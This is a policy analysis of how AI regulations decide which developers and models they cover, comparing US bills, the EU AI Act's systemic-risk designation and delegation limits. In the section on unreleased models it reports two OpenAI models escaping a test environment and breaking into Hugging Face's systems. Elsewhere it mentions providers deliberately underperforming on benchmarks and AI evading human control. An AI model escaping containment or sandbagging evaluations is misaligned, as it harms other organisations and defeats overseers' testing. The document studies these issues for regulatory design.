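A government can avoid definitions by naming the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to carry it out by forming internal safety teams and meeting the year-end deadline for outside auditors.

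Anyone can tell whether this list covers Meta without measuring compute or apportioning spending. A list can also include a company that a formula might miss, such as Nvidia, which is known mainly for its chips. But this list has no stated rule for adding companies, and it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. A voluntary accord also covers only companies that agree to join, and careless developers may be less willing to do so.

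Congress can name companies in a binding law, as it did in 2024 with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A list of companies that must show their AI systems are safe would be most useful as a supplement to a general test, because a new company could become dangerous long before legislators added it.

### Four hard cases

Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is the usual example of a rich developer with no revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts its value at $32 billion. The post says that the June draft would have let such a laboratory train frontier models without any duties under it, and that the July bill fixes this. The first claim looks overstated, since the Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft imposed duties on all frontier developers and extra duties on large ones.

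The fix is also partial. A developer has to meet both money tests to count as large, so one with no revenue stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $30 billion. It must publish a report only when it deploys a model. If it uses its models only in-house, it may have no duties until it has a critical safety incident, and no auditor checks whether it reports one. Requiring only one of the two tests would cover this developer, but it would also cover any company that had trained a frontier model and had more than $50 million in sales. A test of spending alone, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, fits this case better.

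A state-backed foreign developer is harder to cover. Its government may give it free computing time, and the bill counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", which might exclude a supercomputer that the government built for itself. The rule on affiliates could make the developer easier to cover, because if the same government also controls an oil company, the oil company's sales arguably count toward the developer's revenue. American officials would have trouble checking any of these figures. They would also have trouble enforcing a duty if the developer has no office or customers in the United States and just publishes its weights.

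A developer in the top tier might also move its riskiest research into a new company with no sales, so that the research falls below the threshold. If the parent controls the new company, a well-written rule on affiliates adds their figures together. But the July bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it might miss a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. It also doesn't define control, which leaves open whether a 40% shareholder that supplies all of a laboratory's chips controls the laboratory.

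Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes. Banking regulators, for example, use tests of common control, and labor law can treat several companies as one employer. They also expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. These arguments are convincing for a shell company, but less so when researchers leave to found an independent laboratory with outside investors. That laboratory really is small by these measures, even if its founders know how to build a dangerous model.

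A spending trigger can also cover a large company whose models are all harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would exclude a bank that spends $2 billion a year on fraud detection, because fraud detection is not general-purpose research. The July bill would also exclude the bank, as long as it never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. But if the bank trained one such model to draft documents, all its AI spending would count, including the spending on fraud detection. If the total reached $10 billion over three years, the bank would join the leading AI developers in the top tier. It could afford the assessment, but a verification organization would be using scarce experts on a model that probably didn't need them.

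### Danger and ability to pay

The main objection to a size trigger is that a company's size reflects what it can afford but is a weak guide to how dangerous its models are. Size was a better guide when greater capability required ever larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes how regulation was easier then, because frontier developers needed so much computing power and energy that officials could identify them by tracking those resources. Size becomes a weaker guide as developers find ways to build capable models without such large runs. At the chip prices above, a model trained on DNA sequences with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $150,000 to train, so a company of almost any size could build one.

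Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for how to regulate them. They argue that rules for the largest companies would still be needed, because new kinds of danger, such as sophisticated deception by AI agents, are likely to appear first in the most advanced systems. They also point out that few officials understand the technology, so it makes sense to concentrate on a few companies. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that exempting smaller developers is attractive for reasons of competition.

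It is also reasonable to consider a developer's ability to pay. A $5 million safety case costs a company with $5 billion in revenue a thousandth of that revenue, but it could close a start-up with $10 million, which would harm competition and research. However, having less money doesn't make the start-up's model any safer. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, it is better to still require the evidence but make it less expensive to produce, for example by having a government laboratory run the tests.

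Size is a better trigger for duties that concern the organization, such as protecting weights, vetting staff and controlling internal use. A large developer has more that could be stolen, and one failure there can affect more systems. But size is a poor way to decide whose models need watching. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could halt any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. However, only verification organizations would have a duty to refer such a risk to the Secretary, and only very large developers would have to hire a verification organization.

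## How the EU designates models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act combines a fixed compute threshold with decisions about individual models. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. In both cases, the provider must meet the Act's requirements for systemic risk.

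### Two ways into the category

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

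Training compute is therefore evidence of high-impact capabilities, not part of their definition. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would qualify without any decision by the European Commission if it matched the best models, but its provider would probably not have to notify the Commission. Although Article 52 requires notification for every model with high-impact capabilities, the Commission's guidelines currently apply this duty only when a model passes the compute threshold or a provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has such capabilities. This interpretation would not require notification for an efficient model like DeepSeek V3.

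The guidelines also say that the level of capability that counts as high-impact rises as the most advanced models improve. A model could therefore stop having high-impact capabilities without changing, just as it could fall below a compute threshold that rises with the largest training run.

### A model above the threshold

Suppose a developer plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and calculates on March 1 that training will take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it knows that the model will meet the condition. The deadline is therefore March 15, even if training starts in April. The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at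 it.

When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It can try to show that the model does not, or will not, match the most advanced models. The Commission expects benchmark results as evidence, or forecasts if the model is not yet finished. It also strongly advises developers to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools.

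Alternatively, the developer can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. It is less clear how the Commission would treat a developer that left all virology out of the training data, because that is a safeguard but also affects what the model can do.

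The developer carries the burden of proof. According to the guidelines, a developer that disputes its model's capabilities has to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one trained with 3.6 × 10^25. This is an affirmative burden, but it concerns whether the duties for systemic risk apply. A developer that meets it avoids those duties, whereas a successful safety case under approval regulation gives a developer permission to release its model.

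Rebuttal can partly correct an outdated threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used less than a thirtieth of the compute that Grok 3 probably used in 2025, so its developer may be able to show that it is well behind the best models. But the Commission has to consider these arguments one model at a time. If at least 103 models are above the threshold by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, and developers object for half of them, officials will have more than 50 cases to decide under a provision meant for exceptions.

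Before rejecting a developer's argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. A rejection confirms that the model is in the category. The developer has owed the duties since the model first met the condition, because filing an argument doesn't suspend them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further reinforcement learning brings the model close to the best models. The Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

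If a developer never notifies the Commission, officials can designate the model once they find out about it, and the duties apply from the date the model met the condition. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

Article 52 gives providers a right to request reassessment only for models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A developer whose model is above the threshold and whose argument fails can go to court, but it has no stated right to try again six months later. This is hard to justify, because a model near the threshold falls further behind the most advanced models over time, so an argument that fails in 2026 might deserve to succeed in 2028.

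### A model below the threshold

Suppose a company releases a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and outside researchers find that it is unusually good at planning cyberattacks. The company has no duty to notify the Commission, but the Commission can act on its own initiative, or its scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send it a "qualified alert".

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and identify a contact at the provider. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, and can ask for its source code, but the alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act.

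Article 52 links designation under Annex XIII only to alerts about concrete risk. The other ground for an alert seems to be for models that already qualify. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the Commission should be able to designate models that it did not know about or whose providers failed to report them. The difference between the two grounds should rarely matter, because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

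To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission has to consider all seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. The table applies them to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which the Commission is not known to have considered designating.

| Annex XIII criterion | Qwen2.5-72B | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
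| Number of parameters | 72 billion | Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time |
| Quality or size of the training data | 18 trillion tokens | Quality has no agreed measure |
| Training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy | About 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Already below the threshold |
| Types of input and output | Text to text | Most informative for unusual types, such as biological sequences |
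| Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy and tools | Close to GPT-4o on general benchmarks | Users can add tools later |
| Reach in the EU market | Unknown | The law presumes high impact at 10,000 registered business users |
| Registered end users | Unknown | Nobody has to register to run a downloaded model |

The first three criteria largely overlap, because the numbers of parameters and training tokens mostly determine a dense model's training compute. For a model below the compute threshold, all three will usually weigh against designation, so the case for designating it depends on the other four criteria, especially capability tests.

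Annex XIII does not weight its seven criteria, and the only threshold it sets is for the number of business users. Meeting that threshold establishes only one criterion, that the model has a high impact on the market through its reach. A popular model with mediocre capabilities would be legally awkward to designate, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act's introduction says that a model should also count if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market, but a company designated for its reach alone could argue in court that the definition takes precedence.

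The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. Six months after being designated, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months after that decision.

### How officials could measure the criteria

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

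Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmark scores into one. They used the results of more than 30 models and a statistical technique, principal component analysis, that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. In their example, the combined score is

*S* = 2.60*K* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*M* + 1.98*P* − 5.25

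where *K*, *G*, *M* and *P* are the shares of correct answers on tests of general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA-diamond), difficult mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval). A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model. They used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99.

A model that got 70% on general knowledge, 45% on science, 50% on mathematics and 90% on programming would have a combined score of about 0.97, just too low to qualify. With 46% on science, it would score about 1.01 and qualify. That is a difference of about two correct answers on the 198-question science test. Any threshold has close cases, but a provider could reasonably object if so small a difference decided whether the duties applied to it. The Commission could avoid this by treating scores near the threshold as a reason for more tests.

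Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65% on general knowledge would need no further tests. The rest would take the science and mathematics tests, and those that did well enough would then take the full set, which could include longer programming tasks. As a rough guide, they would consider a benchmark too expensive if it cost more than $1,000 or took a skilled person more than three days to set up and run.

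The choice of reference model matters more than the formula. A great many models on sale in late 2026 would qualify if the reference were GPT-4o, but only a few would if it were the best model available at that time. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to officials and recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. They expect some providers to make their models do badly on purpose. If officials got substantially better results using the methods the provider said it had used, the officials' results would count.

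General benchmarks can miss a model that is mediocre overall but very good at one dangerous task. In a companion study, Vanschoren proposes adding safety benchmarks that test directly for harmful behavior. These are fairly mature for cyberattacks but at an early stage for manipulation and loss of control. Because thorough safety tests are expensive, Vanschoren would run them only on models that pass an initial capability screen or that will operate in high-risk fields. The screen would include cheap tests for manipulation and loss of control. But a model with weak general abilities and strong knowledge of biological weapons could fail the screen and so not be given the test that would have caught it.

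Reach would be easier to measure. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarizes a study, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, that defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Providers would report how many users they have each month, including those who connect through other software. Providers with only a few thousand users would be exempt. The reports would help officials find a widely used model that gives biased or misleading answers.

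### The comparison with gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms, has used a similar procedure since 2023. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services are important ways for businesses to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets numerical thresholds, but the company can try to rebut this.

| | AI Act | Digital Markets Act |
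|---|---|---|
| Presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a €75 billion market value, and a service with 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Time to notify | Two weeks | Two months |
| Time for the Commission to decide | No deadline | 45 working days, or about five months more if it investigates a rebuttal |
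| Start of duties above the threshold | When the model meets the condition | Six months after designation |
| Designation below the threshold | No deadline | After an investigation, which should take no more than a year |
| Reassessment | On request after six months, for Annex XIII designations | At any time if the facts change substantially, and at least every three years |

In September 2023 the Commission designated 22 services belonging to six companies. It immediately accepted arguments for exempting Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, although they met the user thresholds. After investigations of about five months, it also exempted Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. Rebuttals can therefore succeed, at least when a service has many users but is not an important gateway for businesses.

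ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sued after the Commission rejected its rebuttal. It argued that most of its market value came from China, that TikTok was a challenger to larger rivals, and that many TikTok users also used other platforms. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the EU's General Court upheld the designation, noting that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram. The court also found errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none serious enough to change the outcome. ByteDance appealed. It had to comply while the case continued because the court had refused to suspend the designation.

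AI developers can expect a similarly demanding standard, since the two laws describe rebuttal in almost the same words. But arguing that competitors are ahead may work better for them than it did for ByteDance. TikTok can be an important gateway even if it is smaller than Facebook, whereas the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer that proves its model is far behind them has therefore answered the main question, which is whether the model has those capabilities.

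A developer could also use a difference in wording between the two laws in court. The Digital Markets Act requires a company's arguments to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. In the AI Act's procedure, that word appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Article 52 of the AI Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", which a court might decide is a lower standard.

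The Commission has also designated a gatekeeper service below the thresholds. It opened an investigation into iPadOS, the operating system for Apple's tablets, in September 2023 and designated it in April 2024. iPadOS had slightly too few end users to meet the thresholds, but 11 times as many business users as required. Seven months is reasonable for an operating system that people use for years, but it would be slow for an AI model, which its developer may replace within that time and which someone could misuse on the day of its release.

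### What the Commission had done by December 2026

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026. There is also no public record of a qualified alert, a decision on a rebuttal, or the designation of a model below the threshold. Some of these may have happened in private, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish only the list.

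A list would help others besides researchers. A company that substantially modifies another company's model needs to know the original's status to work out its own duties. Outsiders could also point out models missing from the list.

Part of the explanation may be that the system is new. Providers had to comply from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August 2, 2026. In between, its AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office still prefers to start with these dialogues. The scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).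 Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period until August 2027 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests are not public, but GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* describes their main subjects.

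The Commission seems to already have a working list of providers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. The AI Office could not have sent these questions without first deciding which providers they applied to. Mätzler also says the requests show that the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria.

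### Models that a company never releases

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

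It is unclear whether the rules cover unreleased models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, argues that this exclusion leaves them outside the rules. The Commission's guidelines give some support to the opposite reading, since they count pre-training as part of a model's life and can require notification before training ends.

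These positions are compatible if the developer eventually sells the model, because the developer's duties can then cover the earlier stages too. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, so the exclusion may not help OpenAI with that model. The exclusion is a more serious problem for a model that a developer plans to use only in-house. Such a model could be trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP and still never enter the category.

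### Vague criteria, self-reporting and slow decisions

Critics can fairly call Annex XIII vague, since two officials could apply all seven criteria to the same model and reach different conclusions. But the vagueness does less harm than it would in a rule that companies had to apply to themselves, because a provider below the threshold has no duties under Annex XIII until the Commission informs it of a decision, so it cannot break the law by misreading the criteria. The main drawback is that a start-up can't tell in advance whether success will bring new duties. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of models it would and would not designate, as it has done for high-risk systems.

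Self-reporting is a bigger weakness. A developer that estimates its compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification, so officials may never check the estimate, although the true figure could be above the threshold. The Hugging Face incident showed the same dependence on companies. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission can now demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, including those that never notified it, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Fines also give companies with business in the EU a reason to report honestly.

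The Commission also has few people to make these decisions. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, about one for each company that received a request in August. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, there will be three to nine models above the threshold for each of those 36 staff by the end of 2028. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

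Developers of models above the threshold must meet the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers a rebuttal, so a slow decision burdens the developer of a harmless model but leaves the public protected. For a model below the threshold, the duties begin only once the Commission designates it, so a slow decision leaves a dangerous model without those duties. A single deadline for both types of decision would therefore be a mistake if it led a small staff to spend its time on rebuttals. The Commission should give priority to models below the threshold when there is evidence of a concrete risk, particularly if the developer is about to release the weights.

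## Letting regulators change coverage without new legislation

The European Commission can designate an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold, but it has to make a separate case for each one. Lowering the threshold would cover all such models at once. Any fixed threshold will eventually need changing, because companies use more compute each year while the compute needed for a given ability falls. Legislators can keep the power to change the threshold, give it to an agency, or share it with one.

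### From recommending to deciding

Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. Section 22757.14 requires the department to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of industry, academics and others, and how easily developers and outsiders can tell whom the law covers.

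An earlier draft of California's *SB 53* (2025) would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation each year, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new definition could cover only well-resourced companies at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers also seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to propose a new law. Legislators removed this power in response to opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September analysis.

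A US Senate bill that never became law, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would also have left the decision to legislators. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would have advised Congress on changes, based on the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that models could pose. The bill would have let the Commerce Department review a covered model for up to 90 days and prohibit its release.

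The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition by rule, but it takes effect only after "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution must pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature, so the Secretary can't change the definition without new legislation. The Act doesn't guarantee that Congress will vote on a proposed rule.

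California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes this provision, but Arnold and Bernardo overlook it in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) when they describe the final bill as having almost no way to update its scope. The agency's power was still limited, because the bill's $100 million cost test was fixed. At the chip prices used earlier, $100 million buys about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have covered no additional models.

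Under section 3(f) of the July 2026 FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. The official must consider an increase at least every two years and publish the decision. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule. The same section directs the official to set each threshold where it best separates models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, taking better algorithms into account. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP became dangerous, the official would need to lower the compute threshold to follow that instruction, but could only raise it.

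The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill, gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days to "establish capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and to designate the covered models and developers. The bill sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Secretary to give particular weight to dangers such as help with weapons or attempts to evade human control. The duty on developers is light, since they only have to report incidents and certain dangerous capabilities, within seven days. The Secretary designates models by regulation, so covering a new model might take a new regulation unless the first one automatically covers every model above the thresholds.

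In the EU, Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds for systemic risk when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules that change or add to non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 52, the Commission may also use them to update the seven criteria in Annex XIII. It can therefore widen or narrow coverage, which no official can do alone under most of the American bills.

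| Law or bill | Can officials widen coverage? | Can officials narrow it? | Scheduled review of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | Every year |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | No | No | At least every two years |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | No | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No | Yes | At least every two years |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Yes | None |
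| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Yes, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Yes, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None in these articles |

### How the EU makes and blocks a delegated act

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state before adopting the act, then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can object within three months or extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopted a new compute threshold on January 15, 2027, the threshold would normally take effect in mid-April at the earliest, or in mid-July after an extension. It could take effect sooner if both institutions said they would not object. Drafting and consultation would add several months before adoption.

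To block the act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither can amend the act, so each has to accept or reject it as a whole. If both do nothing, the act takes effect, whereas a new definition under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill fails if Congress does nothing. Busy legislatures often do nothing, so this difference probably matters more than the wording of either clause.

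The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of an area for legislation. This is meant to leave the main political choices to elected representatives and national governments, and to prevent the Commission from rewriting them. In 2012, for example, the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules that gave border guards powers over ships at sea. The court held that such powers involved political choices and affected fundamental rights, so the EU's legislators had to decide on them.

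The Act expressly lets the Commission change the compute threshold, but Article 97 gives it no power to change the definition of high-impact capabilities or to add a licensing requirement. A very large change to the threshold might also be open to challenge. If the Commission lowered it to 10^23 FLOP, nearly every general-purpose model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, and a developer could argue that this erased the legislators' distinction between models with systemic risk and other general-purpose models.

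The Commission describes the AI Act as "easy and quick to adapt". The procedure for adapting the Act is fairly quick, but the Commission has not used it to change the compute threshold in the more than two years since the Act entered into force.

### Limits on delegation in the United States

Congress can give federal agencies similar power, but courts may strike down or narrow what an agency does with it. The limits below apply to federal agencies, so they wouldn't prevent California from giving such power to a state agency.

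Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let an agency write rules only if the statute provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This test is easy to pass, and *Legal Considerations* notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in 2019, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies would fill in the details. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court kept the older test and upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Congress can still reduce the risk that a court will strike down its statute by naming the harm it wants to prevent and the factors an agency must weigh, as the FRONTIER Act does.

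The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. Under it, courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorized it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to cut power plants' carbon emissions by shifting generation to cleaner sources. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that the doctrine forces Congress to speak clearly on the technical questions it wanted agencies to settle.

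*Legal Considerations* gives a hypothetical example in which Congress requires licenses for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" that define them. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold when a new type of system becomes dangerous with little training compute. A skeptical court might hold that Congress had not clearly authorized such a large expansion. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers it certain that approval rules for AI would raise questions under this major questions doctrine, and recommends that the statute explicitly authorize the most important measures, such as restrictions on open models. A rule that only required incident reports would be less vulnerable to such a challenge because it would impose much smaller costs.

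In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court also ended the rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In 2010, the Energy Department interpreted "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small, but a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today, the judges would probably decide for themselves which reading was better.

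Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a statutory term. The Court accepted this in *Loper Bright*, even as it ended judicial deference to agencies based on statutory ambiguity. A statute that tells the Commerce Secretary to define "frontier model" by regulation would therefore be much easier to defend in court than one that just uses the term and leaves its meaning open to a lawsuit. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

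A clause that addressed all these risks might read:

> The Secretary shall define "covered model" by regulation. The Secretary may raise or lower the compute threshold, or replace it with a test of capability, so that the definition covers all models that could materially help someone cause mass casualties, and no others. No person may release a covered model without the Secretary's approval.

The first sentence expressly lets the Secretary define the term. The second lets the Secretary change the measure and guides that choice. The third makes clear that Congress knew coverage would mean licensing. The Secretary could still face claims that a particular definition was unreasonable, and "materially help" would need its own definition.

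Congress cannot copy the EU's method of objecting to individual rules. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress can pass a joint resolution to cancel a rule, but the president can veto the resolution and will often support the agency that wrote the rule. If Congress wants a firm check, it has to require its approval before a rule takes effect, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does, but this gives up most of the speed gained by letting regulators change coverage.

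Even without a lawsuit, US rulemaking can be slow. An agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them, and publish a final rule at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time needed to reach a final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of a significant rule typically takes several months. If an agency took a year to write a rule and then waited 180 days, the new threshold would apply about 18 months after work began. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about 5-fold if methods became three times as efficient each year, or about 32-fold if they became ten times as efficient. The agency would therefore have to choose a threshold for conditions 18 months ahead. Congress can shorten the process by statute, and an agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department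 did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for new limits on chip exports to China.

### What happened to the $50 billion bank threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed stricter rules on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could raise the threshold for some of these rules, such as those on plans for winding up a failed bank, but not for the main requirements on capital, liquidity and stress tests. Regional banks complained that the law treated them like the largest Wall Street banks. Barney Frank, one of the law's two namesakes, came to agree that $50 billion was too low.

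Congress took eight years to change the $50 billion threshold. In May 2018, it raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. It did so mainly because it had changed its mind about which banks were dangerous. Automatic adjustment for inflation would not have satisfied the critics, since it would have raised the 2010 threshold to only about $58 billion.

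Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023. The old law would have applied the full set of stricter rules to it, but under the new one the Federal Reserve chose a lighter set for banks of that size. The Federal Reserve's own review found that weaker requirements and supervision had contributed to the failure, along with the bank's poor management. People still disagree about whether the old rules would have saved it. But the case is a warning about both fixed thresholds and regulators' discretion. Congress left an unpopular threshold in place for eight years, and when it gave officials discretion to cover mid-sized banks, they used it cautiously.

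AI thresholds need changing much more often. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 6,600-fold over the same eight years.

### Whether to delegate

Speed is the best argument for delegation. When Nvidia redesigned its chips to get around export limits, the Commerce Department took a year to restrict the new versions, but it didn't have to wait for Congress to pass a law. An agency can also hire specialists in AI testing, while most legislators and their staff have to follow many subjects at once. Legislators also can't predict every gap when they write a law. In 2023, few would have thought to specify how a compute threshold should treat a model that reasons for hours before it answers.

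Delegation may also make it easier for companies to capture the regulator. A few wealthy companies have the data and experts that an agency needs, and may later hire its staff. They have a strong interest in narrower coverage, while the public rarely notices a change in a technical definition. But legislators are open to the same pressure, as the weakening of SB 53 shows. An agency that has to publish its evidence and answer comments may resist this pressure better than legislators negotiating in private.

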